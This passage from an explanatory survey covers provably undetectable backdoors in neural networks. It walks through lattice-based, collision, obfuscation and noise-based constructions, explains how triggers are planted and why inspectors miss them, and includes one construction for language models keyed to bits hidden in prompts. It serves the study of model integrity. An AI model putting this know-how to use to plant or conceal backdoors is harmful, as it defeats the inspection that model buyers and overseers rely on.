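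This argument by Bruna and colleagues requires $\gamma$ to be at least $2\sqrt{n}$ in $n$ dimensions, and it yields a quantum algorithm for lattice problems. *Continuous LWE is as Hard as LWE* (Gupte, Vafa and Vaikuntanathan, 2022) gives a more direct argument that converts ordinary LWE samples into CLWE samples by smoothing whole numbers into real ones and then reshaping the uniform distribution into a Gaussian. The backdoor can therefore rest, without any quantum step, on the assumption behind much of the encryption designed to resist quantum computers.

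### How far the trigger has to move

In the basic construction, the key $\gamma s$ changes every coordinate and moves the input by its length $\gamma$, which is at least $2\sqrt{d}$ in $d$ dimensions. This change would be no smaller than an ordinary adversarial example. Goldwasser and colleagues shrink it by planting the pancakes in a random subset of about $d^{1/c}$ coordinates, for any constant $c$, and filling the rest with independent Gaussian numbers. The key is then zero outside the subset and has length $2d^{1/(2c)}$. With a million coordinates and $c = 3$, the trigger differs from the original input in 100 coordinates and lies at a distance of 20 from it.

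The smaller change can weaken the backdoor's security, which now depends on the size of the subset rather than the size of the network. An inspector faces a CLWE problem in 100 dimensions instead of a million. In theory the problem stays hard because $d^{1/c}$ still grows as a power of $d$, but in a network of fixed size, a very small key could make the backdoor easy to find. Gupte and colleagues improve this trade-off by proving that CLWE remains hard when few coordinates of the secret are non-zero. If LWE resists even attacks that take almost exponential time, a key whose length grows only slightly faster than $\sqrt{\log d}$ is enough.

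The trigger moves an input by a distance of 20. An input with a million coordinates of size around 1 has length 1,000, so this is a change of only 2%. But a network with these weights treats two inputs as related only when they are less than about half a unit apart, and 20 is about 40 times that distance.

### Why statistical tests miss the pattern

Many earlier defences use a spectral test to detect backdoors. The tester computes the covariance of a set of vectors, which measures how much they vary in each direction, and looks for a direction in which they vary unusually. Backdoors planted by corrupting training data often create such a direction.

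Pancake weights have almost exactly the same variance along the secret direction as ordinary Gaussian weights. Their layers are closely spaced, and the number of vectors in each layer follows a bell curve, so the average of any smooth function over the layers is almost the same as its average over a Gaussian. The covariance still differs slightly from normal, and Bruna and colleagues show that a test based on it can solve CLWE in time that grows like $e^{\gamma^2}$. With $\gamma = 2\sqrt{n}$ this is $e^{4n}$, or about $10^{174}$ for a key with 100 non-zero coordinates, ignoring constants.

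The same paper also proves a lower bound for statistical-query algorithms, a broad class of methods that use the samples only through averages. These algorithms need more than polynomially many queries to detect the pancakes. The bound requires no assumption about lattices, but it applies only to this class. The reduction covers every efficient method, including spectral tests, if the lattice problems are hard.

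An inspector who knew the direction $s$ could see the pattern at once by projecting each weight vector onto it. But a high-dimensional space has exponentially many directions to try, and a guess close to $s$ looks no different from one far from it.

### The version with ReLU units

To show that the method isn't peculiar to cosines, Goldwasser and colleagues give a second, more roughly worked-out example. The honest network computes $\max(0, \langle g_i, x\rangle)$ for $m$ random Gaussian vectors $g_i$, averages the results, and returns $+1$ if the average exceeds a threshold. The backdoored network draws its vectors from

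$$g_i \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\; I_d + \theta\,\nu\nu^{\top}),$$

which is a Gaussian with variance $1 + \theta$ instead of 1 along a secret direction $\nu$. Only a few coordinates of $\nu$ are non-zero, fewer than about $\sqrt{d}$. Finding such a direction is called sparse principal component analysis, or sparse PCA.

Activate adds $\lambda\nu$ to the input, for some number $\lambda$ greater than $1/\theta$, which makes the inner products $\langle g_i, x'\rangle$ vary more widely. Negative values count as zero, so a wider spread raises the average. For an input of length 1, the average is normally about 0.40. If that input is at right angles to $\nu$, then with $\theta = 1$ and $\lambda = 2$ the average rises to about 1.20. The backdoor can push the average above the threshold but not below it.

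Here the pattern does affect the covariance, but the number of weight vectors is only proportional to $d$. With so few vectors, chance alone makes some directions look much more variable than others. With $m = d$ vectors, the largest variance in any direction among honest weights is about 4, though the true value is 1 everywhere, so a modest excess along $\nu$ doesn't stand out. An inspector could look only at directions with few non-zero coordinates, where chance produces smaller extremes, but there are too many combinations of coordinates to check. The evidence that no shortcut exists comes from the planted clique problem, because a fast detector could be used to find hidden cliques in random graphs, which is believed to be hard.

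This network is a weak example of a classifier. When $m$ is large, the average over random weights is close to the input's length divided by $\sqrt{2\pi}$, whatever its direction, so the network does little more than measure length. Moving the same input by 2 at right angles to itself, even in a direction unrelated to $\nu$, would raise the average to about 0.89. Goldwasser and colleagues present the network as a possible starting point for further training and say they did not try to optimise the construction. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* later used sparse PCA on classifiers that had already been trained.

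### What the argument depends on

The proof depends on knowing the distribution of honestly generated weights. This is easy for random Fourier features, because the method draws the first-layer weights from a Gaussian distribution and doesn't train them. In most neural networks, the first layer also starts out random, but training changes it.

That difference affects the trigger more than the concealment. If Snoogle started an ordinary training run from pancake weights, a detector for the finished network would still give an algorithm for solving CLWE, because the analyst in the reduction could run the same training. The backdoor would stay hidden, but it might stop working, because training could move the weights off the pancake layers. Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether such a backdoor can survive further training.

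The construction is restricted to one hidden layer for a similar reason. Flipping the sign of every hidden unit flips the sign of their weighted sum, but it doesn't necessarily flip the output of further nonlinear layers. Even adding a constant to the sum would break this symmetry. Adding layers doesn't expose the pattern, but an attacker would need a new way to make it control the answer.

Snoogle must also control the random draws, so the attack would fail if the bank supplied them. Snoogle doesn't need to influence the data, the architecture or the fitting of the output weights. If the bank left the draws to Snoogle, Snoogle could even give the bank a valid cryptographic proof that it had produced the backdoored model by running the agreed algorithm on the agreed data.

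This backdoor is computationally but not statistically undetectable, so hiding it also depends on the inspector's limited computing time. The pattern is present in the weights, and the first layer contains enough vectors to identify it. An inspector with unlimited time could try a fine grid of directions until finding one along which every weight vector lies near a half-integer.

### One trigger gives away the key

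Every trigger differs from its original input by the same vector, $\mathsf{bk}$. A customer who buys a cleaned profile can subtract the old application from the new one to get $\mathsf{bk}$, then add it to anyone else's application. Unlike this backdoor, the signature backdoor can't be copied by a customer, but an inspector can notice it. In 2022 Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether any natural training method allows a backdoor that inspectors can't notice and customers can't copy.

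A leaked trigger also gives the bank evidence of the backdoor. Once the bank has a candidate key, it can take the key's inner product with each weight vector. Honest weights would give fractional parts spread evenly between 0 and 1, while backdoored weights give fractional parts close to one half. An honest weight vector would land within 0.1 of one half about one time in five, so 1,200 honest vectors would essentially never all do so. The guarantee of undetectability therefore applies only to a model examined on its own, before anyone has seen a trigger alongside its original.

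### What happened when a team built it

The 2022 paper contains proofs and pseudocode but no program. In September 2026, *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* reported a working version written in Python with the numerical libraries NumPy and SciPy. The main test used inputs with 64 coordinates, a key with 10 non-zero coordinates, 1,200 hidden units and 6,000 training examples. The backdoored model classified 68.8% of clean inputs correctly, compared with 68.4% for an honestly trained model.

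At first the key worked less reliably than the theorem guarantees, reversing between 83% and 87% of answers in different runs. This was because the program set the tolerance to $\tau = 0.1$, the loosest value that met one of the theorem's conditions, which made the error term $\sqrt{m}\,\tau$ about 3.5. With $\tau = 0.001$, the error term fell to about 0.035 and the key almost never failed.

| Tolerance | Method of drawing weights | Answers reversed by the real key | Answers reversed by a random key | $p$-value, weights against a Gaussian |
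|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | draw and discard | 82.8% | 49.0% | 0.394 |
| 0.001 | draw and discard | 99.8% | 48.8% | 0.415 |
| 0.001 | direct | 99.9% | 50.0% | 0.981 |

The "draw and discard" method generates ordinary Gaussian vectors and keeps those that fall near a layer. At a tolerance of 0.1, it keeps about one in five. Under the tighter rule, with keys that have 32 or more non-zero coordinates, it would need 10 million to 100 million attempts to fill the first layer. The direct method picks a layer first, as in the three steps above, so it discards no vectors.

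The team compared backdoored and clean models with six tests. Two checked whether the individual weights followed a Gaussian distribution. A third, spectral test counted directions with more variance than random-matrix theory allows for clean weights. The other three compared the distribution of raw scores, the share of positive answers and the pattern of confidence on ordinary inputs. None found a difference at the usual 5% significance level, and the spectral test found no unusual directions. The team also ran one test of the weights and one of the outputs across ten settings, including the main one, with up to 128 input coordinates and up to 40 non-zero coordinates in the key. Neither test found a significant difference at any setting.

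These results show that the attack needs no specialised software, but they are much weaker evidence of how hard it is to detect. All six tests are generic, and theory already predicts that such tests will fail. To check that the tests were sensitive enough, the team ran them on pairs of clean models and again found no differences. That shows the tests don't raise false alarms, but a test that never finds anything would pass the same check. A better control would have been a deliberately clumsy backdoor that the tests should detect.

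The keys were also very small. Lattice problems in 10 dimensions are easy, so an attack designed for CLWE might succeed where the generic tests did not. The team acknowledges that it chose the sizes for convenience and that they provide no cryptographic security. It expected detection to become easier as the key covered a larger share of the coordinates, and was reassured to find no such trend. The 2022 proof gives reason to expect the opposite, because a key with more non-zero coordinates corresponds to a CLWE problem in more dimensions.

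The tests didn't cover an inspector who chooses each query based on earlier answers, or one who keeps records. Keeping records could expose the backdoor in practice, because every use of the key adds the same vector. A bank that stored its applications might notice the same change recurring among customers who had nothing else in common.

### What follows for certificates of robustness

Suppose someone offers the bank an efficient program that reads a finished model and certifies that no input has an adversarial example within distance $r$. Suppose also that the key is shorter than $r$. If the program certifies 90% of honest models, it must certify almost 90% of backdoored ones, or it could be used to detect the backdoor. But in a backdoored model every input has a trigger within $r$, so all those certificates are false. A program that never issues a false certificate must also refuse to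 certify nearly every honest model.

Careful training of the output layer doesn't prevent the backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues allow any method of fitting that layer, including methods that produce linear classifiers with a proof of robustness. Such a proof covers small changes in the numbers that reach the output layer, but the trigger reverses the sign of all those numbers. That is a very large change to the layer's input, even if few coordinates of the model's input have changed.

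The argument works only if honest models are robust at distance $r$. If they aren't, a program that does not certify them is correct. Honest models built from random Fourier features at the scale of the 2022 construction probably aren't robust at that distance. In the 2026 experiment, a random key reversed about 49% of answers, which the team describes as no better than chance. This rate would be expected if a shift of that size moves an input so far that the network's new answer is unrelated to its old one and either answer is equally likely. Someone without the key could try random shifts and expect to succeed by about the second attempt, which fits the objection of Bogdanov and colleagues that this backdoor gives its owner no exclusive power.

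## Can a backdoor be hidden from a detector with unlimited computing power?

An inspector with unlimited time could find the backdoor in random Fourier features, because the backdoored model's weights follow a pattern that an honestly trained model's weights lack. In 2026 Bogdanov and colleagues constructed a backdoor that mostly escapes even an unlimited search, because honestly trained models also contain what the inspector would look for.

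The backdoor from Bogdanov and colleagues lets the key holder take any input and produce a second one, far from the first, that the model maps to almost the same output. They call such a pair a collision. This is the reverse of the triggers described so far, which change an input slightly and the output a great deal. If the bank used a model from Snoogle to check whether two scanned documents match, a collision would be a pair of different scans that the model treats as the same. The key holder can't choose the output, so this is a narrower power than reversing a loan decision. Whether a similar construction could give more control is an open question.

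### The networks it covers

The model has the form $M(x) = g(Ax)$, where $A$ is the first layer and $g$ is everything after it. The theorem places three constraints on the model.

The first layer must be an $m \times n$ matrix of independent Gaussian numbers, where $m$ is much smaller than $n$, and training must leave it unchanged. Multiplying by such a matrix is a common way to compress data. By the Johnson-Lindenstrauss lemma of 1984, this approximately preserves the distances between points in any fixed set (after rescaling) if $m$ is large enough. The required $m$ grows only with the logarithm of the number of points.

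The later layers must neither stretch nor shrink distances by much. For some constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$, every pair of vectors $u$ and $v$ must satisfy

$$\alpha\|u - v\| \le \|g(u) - g(v)\| \le \beta\|u - v\|.$$

A network can meet this condition by using leaky ReLU units, which multiply negative numbers by a small constant instead of replacing them with zero, and weight matrices that map different inputs to different outputs. No later layer can have fewer outputs than inputs. This excludes the loan classifier, which ends in a single yes or no. Any two approved applications get the same answer from it, so finding a collision doesn't require a key.

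Finally, the inputs must be whole numbers from a bounded range, such as pixel values from 0 to 255. Otherwise anyone could find collisions. Since $A$ has more columns than rows, basic linear algebra gives a non-zero vector $v$ with $Av = 0$, so $x$ and $x + v$ have the same output. *Adaptive Robustness of Hypergrid Johnson-Lindenstrauss* (Bogdanov, Rosen and colleagues, 2025) explains that both halves of the condition are necessary. If inputs only had to be bounded, an attacker could shrink $v$ until it fitted. If they only had to be whole numbers, the attacker could scale $v$ up until rounding it made almost no difference.

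### Planting the key

With $m = 1$, the matrix is a list of $n$ random numbers, and the key is a way of splitting the list into two groups with nearly equal sums. Let $a$ be the list, and let $z_i$ be $+1$ if the $i$th number goes in one group and $-1$ if it goes in the other. The difference between the two sums is $\langle a, z\rangle$. With $m$ rows, a single split has to balance $m$ lists at once.

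It is hard to find a very good split for lists that somebody else has drawn. Snoogle avoids the problem by choosing the split first:

1. Pick $z$ at random from the $2^n$ vectors whose entries are all $+1$ or $-1$.
2. For each row, pick a tiny target $b_i$ between $-\kappa\sqrt{n}$ and $\kappa\sqrt{n}$, following the part of the bell curve that lies in that range.
3. Draw the row $a_i$ from a Gaussian distribution, restricted to vectors with $\langle a_i, z\rangle = b_i$.
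4. Train the rest of the network exactly as agreed.

The number $\kappa$ sets how close the matrix comes to cancelling $z$, and the construction uses a value of about $2^{-n/m}$. Step 3 is fast because Snoogle can draw an ordinary Gaussian row and shift it along $z$ by the right amount. Drawing complete rows until one happened to fit would take on the order of $1/\kappa$ attempts.

Snoogle produces a collision by adding the key $z$ to the input $x$. Since $A(x + z) = Ax + Az$ and $Az$ is almost zero, the first layer gives nearly the same output for both inputs, and the later layers can't magnify the difference by much.

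Suppose $n = 10{,}000$ and $m = 100$. The inputs $x$ and $x + z$ are then $\sqrt{n} = 100$ apart. A change of that size in an unrelated direction moves the output of the first layer by about $\sqrt{mn} = 1{,}000$. Adding the key $z$ moves it by about $1{,}000/2^{100}$, or roughly $10^{-27}$.

### Why the planted matrix looks honest

An honest matrix also nearly cancels some sign vectors. Let $N(A)$ be the number of sign vectors that a matrix $A$ cancels to within the tolerance $\kappa$. For any particular sign vector, an honest row meets the tolerance with probability about $0.8\kappa$, and all $m$ rows meet it with probability about $(0.8\kappa)^m$. There are $2^n$ sign vectors, so the average count is

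$$\mathbb{E}[N] \approx 2^n (0.8\kappa)^m.$$

With $\kappa = 2.5 \times 2^{-n/m}$ this comes to about $2^m$, which is roughly $10^{30}$ in the example.

Snoogle's procedure could have arrived at a given matrix from any of the sign vectors that the matrix nearly cancels. It therefore produces matrices with more of these vectors more often. If $\rho_0$ is the honest probability density and $\rho_1$ the backdoored one,

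$$\rho_1(A) = \rho_0(A)\,\frac{N(A)}{\mathbb{E}[N]}.$$

Snoogle is 10% more likely than an honest trainer to produce a matrix with 10% more solutions than average. If every matrix had the same number of solutions, the two would produce matrices with identical distributions. The proof therefore has to show that the number of solutions varies little between matrices.

The variation depends on pairs of sign vectors. If a matrix nearly cancels one vector, it is slightly more likely to nearly cancel others that overlap with it. Two random sign vectors typically have an overlap of about $1/\sqrt{n}$ on a scale from 0 to 1, which raises the chance that a row nearly cancels both by a factor of roughly $1 + 1/(2n)$. Over $m$ rows the increase is about $m/(2n)$, or 0.5% in the example. Pairs of very similar vectors have a much stronger effect, but they are so rare that most of the variation comes from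 pairs nearly at right angles.

Bogdanov and colleagues make this precise by proving that

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[N^2]}{\mathbb{E}[N]^2} \le 1 + O\left(\frac{m}{n}\log\frac{n}{m} + e^{-\Omega(m)}\right).$$

The total variation distance between honest and backdoored matrices is therefore of order $\sqrt{m/n}$, up to a logarithmic factor. Ignoring that factor and constants, the distance in the example is 0.1. The finished networks are at least as close as the matrices, because Snoogle does everything else honestly and applying the same process to two distributions can't make them easier to tell apart.

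Cryptographers already plant secrets in hash functions by a similar method. Those functions use modular arithmetic, whose symmetry makes the number of solutions equal or nearly equal for every instance. Neural networks use real numbers and lack that symmetry, so counting the solutions required a new proof.

### How much the key is worth

A hidden key is worth little if other people can do as well without it. Bogdanov and colleagues therefore define the strength of a backdoor as a ratio,

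$$\text{strength} = \frac{\delta_1}{\delta_0}.$$

Here $\delta_0$ is a gap between outputs that the key holder can achieve from any starting input. An efficient outsider, even with access to every weight, has only a negligible chance of finding even one pair of inputs whose outputs have a gap as small as $\delta_1$. A strength above 1 means that the key lets its holder do something that others cannot.

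For this backdoor, the strength is at least of order

$$\frac{\alpha}{\beta}\cdot\frac{2^{n/m}}{\sqrt{nm}},$$

up to a small power of $m$. If the later layers preserve distances well, so that $\alpha/\beta$ is close to 1, the example gives $2^{100}/1{,}000$, or about $10^{27}$.

The bound on outsiders comes from a reduction. If an outsider finds two colliding inputs, their difference is a vector of small whole numbers that $A$ nearly cancels. Vafa and Vaikuntanathan (2025), in *Symmetric Perceptrons, Number Partitioning and Lattices*, proved that finding sign vectors that $A$ nearly cancels is hard if standard lattice problems are hard in the worst case, and the 2025 paper by Bogdanov and colleagues covers larger whole numbers. Much better solutions exist than anyone knows how to find. In the example, an honest matrix cancels some sign vectors to within about $10^{-30}$, while the best efficient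 algorithm known reaches about $\sqrt{m/n} = 0.1$.

These hardness results concern honest matrices, but the outsider is working on a backdoored one. A total variation distance of 0.1 is too large to extend the results to backdoored matrices, because an outsider who succeeded on 5% of them might still fail on every honest one. The proof therefore uses a stricter measure of closeness, the Rényi divergence, to show that an outsider who succeeds with probability $p$ on backdoored matrices must succeed with probability of at least about $p^2$ on honest ones. A 5% success rate on backdoored matrices would imply a rate of at least about 0.25% on honest ones, which is still far too high if the lattice problems are hard.

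### The objection to the 2022 backdoor

The same test of strength can be applied to the backdoor in random Fourier features by comparing the smallest change that an outsider can find with the change made using the key. Goldwasser and colleagues argued that the key allows a smaller change, because natural adversarial examples need a change of about $\sqrt{d}$. But that figure is an upper limit. It comes from a geometric argument that random inputs lie within about $\sqrt{d}$ of the boundary of any non-trivial classifier, and the boundary of a particular network may be much closer.

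Bogdanov and colleagues report that the 2022 backdoor has a strength below one. They credit the observation to Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn and don't derive it, but related theorems make it plausible. *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks* (2021) proves that, for inputs of length $\sqrt{d}$, one step in the direction that changes the output fastest usually reverses the answer. The step's length is about 1, however large $d$ is. *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (2022) proves similar results for other kinds of unit and for deeper networks.

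By comparison, the key in the earlier example, for a network with a million inputs, had a length of 20. If a step of length 1 also worked there, the strength would be about 1/20. This is only a rough estimate, because the theorems concern networks with entirely random weights, whereas random Fourier features have a trained output layer.

The objection undermines the claim that only the key holder can exploit the model, but it doesn't affect the 2022 proof that inspectors can't detect the backdoor. If a bank used such a model, anyone who could compute a gradient could exploit it, whether or not Snoogle had tampered with it.

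### What still depends on a hard problem

Unlike the backdoor in random Fourier features, the 2026 backdoor needs no hardness assumption to stay hidden, because the bound on total variation distance holds against every algorithm. The theorem uses a hardness assumption only to show that outsiders can't find collisions of their own. In *Backdoors in ML*, a lecture at MIT, Vafa (2026) names LWE as that assumption.

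If somebody found a fast algorithm for lattice problems, the 2026 backdoor would therefore remain as well hidden as before, but there would no longer be a proof that its key lets the holder do anything outsiders can't. Outsiders might still be unable to find collisions, because the known proofs show only that collisions are hard to find if lattice problems are hard. Whether easy lattice problems would make collisions easy to find is an open question.

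An inspector with unlimited time could list every sign vector that Snoogle's matrix nearly cancels. In the example, the list would have around $10^{30}$ entries, and an honest matrix would have a similar list. Nothing in the weights would show which vector Snoogle had chosen. The backdoor is Snoogle's knowledge of one entry on the list, which an honest trainer could not feasibly obtain.

That knowledge could also prove who trained a model. Bogdanov and colleagues suggest that a trainer could publish $z$ so that anyone could check that the model's outputs on $0$ and $z$ almost agree. Others could then copy $z$, so a trainer who wanted to prove ownership repeatedly would need a zero-knowledge proof, which demonstrates knowledge of a secret without revealing it.

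As with random Fourier features, a careless attacker could reveal the key by leaking a single pair of inputs, and that pair would also be strong evidence of tampering.

### A simple test that beats guessing

The distance of 0.1 is small but not negligible in the cryptographic sense, and an inspector can exploit it with a simple test that sums the squares of all the entries in the first layer. In an honest matrix, this sum averages $mn$, which is 1,000,000 in the example, with a standard deviation of about 1,414. Planting the key removes almost all of each row's variation along $z$, which lowers the average by about 1 per row, to 999,900.

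If the inspector flags every matrix with a total below 999,950, they will flag about 51.4% of backdoored matrices and 48.6% of honest ones, an advantage of about 0.03. Bogdanov and colleagues prove that the test's advantage is of order $\sqrt{m/n}$, so no test can improve on it by much more than a logarithmic factor.

A bank that buys one model learns almost nothing from this test. In the example, a regulator would have to average the totals from about 3,200 of the supplier's models, each with its own first layer, to be right about 98% of the time. Snoogle could weaken the test by compressing the input more, but even with $m = 1$ the distance is of order $1/\sqrt{n}$, which is not negligible. The construction therefore does not meet the 2022 standard at any size.

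Each layer of the network can also weaken the guarantee, although Vafa notes that the theorem sets no hard limit on the number of layers. A leaky ReLU with the usual constant of 0.01 may shrink some distances by a factor of 100 while leaving others unchanged, so the guaranteed strength can fall by a factor of 100 per layer. Starting from $10^{27}$, a network with 10 layers would keep about $10^7$, and one with 14 would have no guarantee left. This is a worst-case calculation, and the key might remain useful in deeper networks.

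### What the experiments tested

Bogdanov and colleagues built a small version for Fashion-MNIST, a collection of 70,000 greyscale pictures of clothing, each 28 pixels square. The network turns each picture into an embedding, a list of numbers meant to be similar for similar items. They chose embeddings because a classifier would have to narrow to ten outputs, which would violate the second constraint. The first layer compressed 784 pixels to 256 numbers. A simple classifier using the embeddings got about 89% of test pictures right, compared with at most about 84% for purely linear models, so a network can meet the constraints and still learn something useful.

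Changing each pixel by 1 out of 255 barely alters a picture, so the team added a multiple of $z$ to get a larger effect. They also made the pictures greyer to keep the altered pixels within range, which reduced accuracy to about 86.5%. In the published example, the embedding of an ankle boot was much closer to that of its altered version than to that of another ankle boot.

This demonstrates the mechanism, but the theorem implies little about a network this small. Ignoring constants, with $n = 784$ and $m = 256$, the estimated distance is 0.57 and the strength formula gives about 0.02. The team left the exact distance for future work.

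A second set of experiments tested whether outsiders could find a vector as good as the key for a single layer. One method changed only the input whose column in the matrix was smallest. Another, online balancing, went through the columns one at a time and kept the running total small. A third took an exact solution in real numbers and rounded it. The table shows the size of $Az$ for the vector each method found, where smaller is better. For the last two methods, it shows the best of 100 runs.

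| Inputs ($n$) | Rows ($m$) | Planted key | Smallest column | Online balancing | Rounding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | $1.6 \times 10^{-10}$ | 0.14 | 0.03 | 0.09 |
| 100 | 20 | $2.6 \times 10^{-10}$ | 0.31 | 0.09 | 0.16 |
| 100 | 30 | $3.3 \times 10^{-10}$ | 0.36 | 0.13 | 0.22 |

The key did about 200 million to 400 million times better than the best other method. But these matrices cancel the key far more exactly than the theorem allows. With 100 inputs and 10 rows, an honest matrix cancels its best sign vectors to within about one part in a thousand. The chance that it would cancel any sign vector as exactly as these matrices cancel the key is below $10^{-60}$. An inspector with unlimited time could therefore find the key and be practically certain of tampering.

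Bogdanov and colleagues acknowledge that keys this strong are no longer statistically hidden, but suggest they may still be computationally hidden. The evidence for this is preliminary. LLL, a standard algorithm for finding short lattice vectors, recovers the key if the cancellation is exact enough. In tests with up to 50 inputs and 3.3 inputs per row, LLL failed as long as $\kappa$ was at least $10^{-m/3}$. The team expects rounding errors to make LLL fail on larger matrices. They also tested each row of a 30-row backdoored matrix for departures from a Gaussian distribution, and every row passed. The test covers only the distribution of individual entries, which planting a key barely changes.

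## Do the constructions extend to the networks people train?

The white-box backdoors described so far hide among Gaussian numbers that training doesn't change, and most networks in use have no such numbers. Their final weights depend on the data and its order, the learning rate and the random starting point, and no known formula describes their distribution. Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space*, describe finding such a formula as an open problem.

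The reduction used for random Fourier features does not work without a known distribution of weights. To prove that Snoogle's edits to a trained network are undetectable, an analyst would need a way to turn Gaussian vectors into a fresh sample of a normally trained network, and nobody knows one.

Two theorems avoid this problem by adding a random step after training. The supplier obfuscates the network in one theorem and adds noise to its weights in the other. Both theorems treat the trained network as fixed and compare the backdoored model with one from an honest supplier who took the same step. Because the randomness in that step has a known distribution, a backdoor can be hidden in it.

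### Obfuscating every model before release

*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* assumes that honest suppliers obfuscate their networks to protect their methods and their training data. The paper compares this to Microsoft distributing Office as binary code without the source. An honest supplier would proceed as follows:

1. Train a network by any method.
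2. Convert it into a Boolean circuit, a program made of AND, OR and NOT gates.
3. Run an indistinguishability obfuscator (iO) on the circuit.
4. Convert the obfuscated circuit back into a network of ReLU units.

The conversions change the network's output only slightly. Step 2 keeps the first $k$ bits of each input coordinate, which shifts the output by at most $L/2^k$, where $L$ limits how fast the output can change with the input. Step 4 is harder because a ReLU network cannot read off a bit exactly, just as it cannot round exactly. For an input with $n$ coordinates, the new network therefore runs the circuit on $2n+1$ slightly shifted copies of the input and takes the median answer. The shifts are small enough that they barely change the output, and most of the copies avoid the points where a bit changes.

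Between steps 2 and 3, Snoogle adds a check to the circuit. The check tests whether the low-order bits of the input contain a secret seed and a valid signature on the remaining bits. If they do, the circuit returns an answer Snoogle chose in advance. Otherwise it returns the original network's answer.

### Why obfuscation alone is not enough

iO guarantees only that nobody can tell apart the obfuscated forms of two circuits that behave identically. The backdoored circuit behaves differently from the honest one on every trigger, so this guarantee does not by itself ensure that the obfuscator hides the check.

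The proof closes the gap with a pseudorandom generator $G$. Suppose $G$ stretches a 128-bit seed into 256 random-looking bits. Snoogle picks a seed $s$ and stores $r = G(s)$ in the circuit. The check then tests whether the bits $y$ in the seed's position satisfy $G(y) = r$.

Now imagine a third circuit, the same as the backdoored one except that $r$ is a truly random string of 256 bits. There are $2^{256}$ such strings, and $G$ can produce at most $2^{128}$ of them. The chance that any seed at all matches $r$ is therefore at most $2^{-128}$. Apart from that tiny chance, the check in the third circuit can never pass, and the circuit behaves exactly like the honest one. Writing $C$ for the honest circuit and $C_r$ for the circuit with the check, the argument has two links:

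$$iO(C) \;\approx\; iO(C_{r\text{ random}}) \;\approx\; iO(C_{r = G(s)}).$$

The first link follows from iO, because the two circuits behave the same. The second follows from the security of $G$, because anyone who could tell these two obfuscated circuits apart could also tell the generator's output from random bits.

The first link also requires the two circuits to be the same size, because the definition of iO covers only circuits of equal size. The honest circuit has no check, so an honest supplier would have to pad it with idle gates, a step that the paper's pipeline does not list.

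This argument would not work with a signature check alone. Valid signatures exist for any properly made verification key, even if nobody can find them, so some inputs would always pass the check and the first link would fail. The generator alone would hide the backdoor, but every trigger would contain the same seed, so a customer who bought one could make more. Using both prevents inspectors from noticing the backdoor and customers from copying it. None of the 2022 constructions had both properties in the white-box setting.

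The paper also explains why an ordinary hard puzzle could not replace the generator. Suppose Snoogle locked the backdoor with a logical formula that has a solution, while honest models contained a formula that has none. The usual conjecture about such formulas covers only the worst case, and a very simple algorithm can solve any fixed formula if the solution is written into the algorithm. A backdoor needs average-case hardness, which a pseudorandom generator provides.

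A language model's input is text, which has no low-order bits to alter. The paper therefore assumes a method of hiding bits in a prompt, for example by choosing which words to misspell. If the hidden bits contain the seed, the program switches from the honest language model to a malicious one stored in the same circuit. This version leaves out the signature, so one leaked trigger reveals the key. The honest circuit would also need much more padding to match the size of one that holds two language models. In 2024, Draguns and colleagues instead built cryptographic functions into a language model's weights so that no efficient search can find the trigger. Eggen and colleagues note that this does not hide the backdoor's presence from someone who reads the weights.

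### What the obfuscation theorem assumes about honest suppliers

The theorem covers any method of training, but only if honest suppliers obfuscate their models. Bogdanov and colleagues object that the honest models must then contain obfuscated circuits, which makes them more contrived than networks with a random first layer. Running time also matters because known obfuscators are slow, but the theorem bounds it only by a polynomial in the size of the circuit and the security parameters, with no estimate for any actual network.

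If no other supplier obfuscates its models, the bank can treat obfuscation as a warning sign. It can also insist on the network from step 1. The paper does not claim that a backdoor could survive this, and its conference version says it is unlikely that every training procedure admits a white-box undetectable backdoor. For example, a fully deterministic procedure always produces the same weights from the same data, so a bank that could rerun it would notice any change.

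Even where the assumption holds, white-box access means less than the term suggests. According to the paper, obfuscation leaves an inspector who has the weights in roughly the same position as one who can only submit queries. The bank has the whole file but can't make sense of it. The result therefore extends the signature backdoor to clients who hold an unreadable copy of the model. This is a real extension, but it falls far short of hiding a backdoor in a network that the client can study.

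### Hiding the backdoor in added noise

*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* works with ordinary pretrained image classifiers. Its attack needs no obfuscation and alters only the fully connected layers at the end of the network, which turn the network's internal description of an image into scores for the possible classes.

The comparison is between two kinds of noisy copy. Take a list of trained weights $w$ that feed one unit in such a layer. In the clean copy and the backdoored copy, the altered weights follow

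$$\mathcal{N}(w,\; \tau^2 I) \qquad \text{and} \qquad \mathcal{N}(w,\; \tau^2 I + \sigma^2 ss^{\top}).$$

Both copies add Gaussian noise of variance $\tau^2$ to the original weights $w$ in every direction. The backdoored copy adds extra variance $\sigma^2$ along a secret direction $s$ with few non-zero coordinates, and a trigger shifts the network's internal description of an image along that direction. An inspector who knows $w$ can subtract it, but is left with the same sparse PCA problem as in the 2022 network of ReLU units. Under the theorem, the backdoor therefore stays hidden even from this inspector if the ratio $\theta = \sigma^2/\tau^2$ is small enough.

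This matters only if the clean copies really are clean. A classifier picks the class with the highest score, so noise that moves every score by less than half the gap between the top two can't change its answer. The paper proves that suitably small noise meets this condition on almost all inputs for which the original network's top score is clearly ahead of the second. In tests, the noisy copies gave the same answer as the originals on 97.2% to nearly 100% of images.

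The team tried the attack on a small convolutional network, ResNet-18 and a Vision Transformer (ViT), which applies the architecture behind language models to patches of an image. The three data sets contained images of everyday objects (CIFAR-10), house numbers (SVHN) and traffic signs (GTSRB). The table gives averages over ten runs.

| Data | Network | Accuracy, clean noisy copy | Accuracy, backdoored copy | Triggers classified as the attacker's target |
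|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Convolutional | 80.0% | 74.1% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 86.8% | 78.3% | 93.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | ViT | 97.5% | 97.3% | 99.6% |
| SVHN | Convolutional | 90.9% | 85.2% | 75.5% |
| SVHN | ResNet-18 | 94.3% | 85.2% | 80.4% |
| SVHN | ViT | 96.9% | 95.5% | 95.5% |
| GTSRB | Convolutional | 88.6% | 80.8% | 75.0% |
| GTSRB | ResNet-18 | 94.4% | 87.4% | 60.8% |
| GTSRB | ViT | 98.0% | 97.6% | 70.8% |

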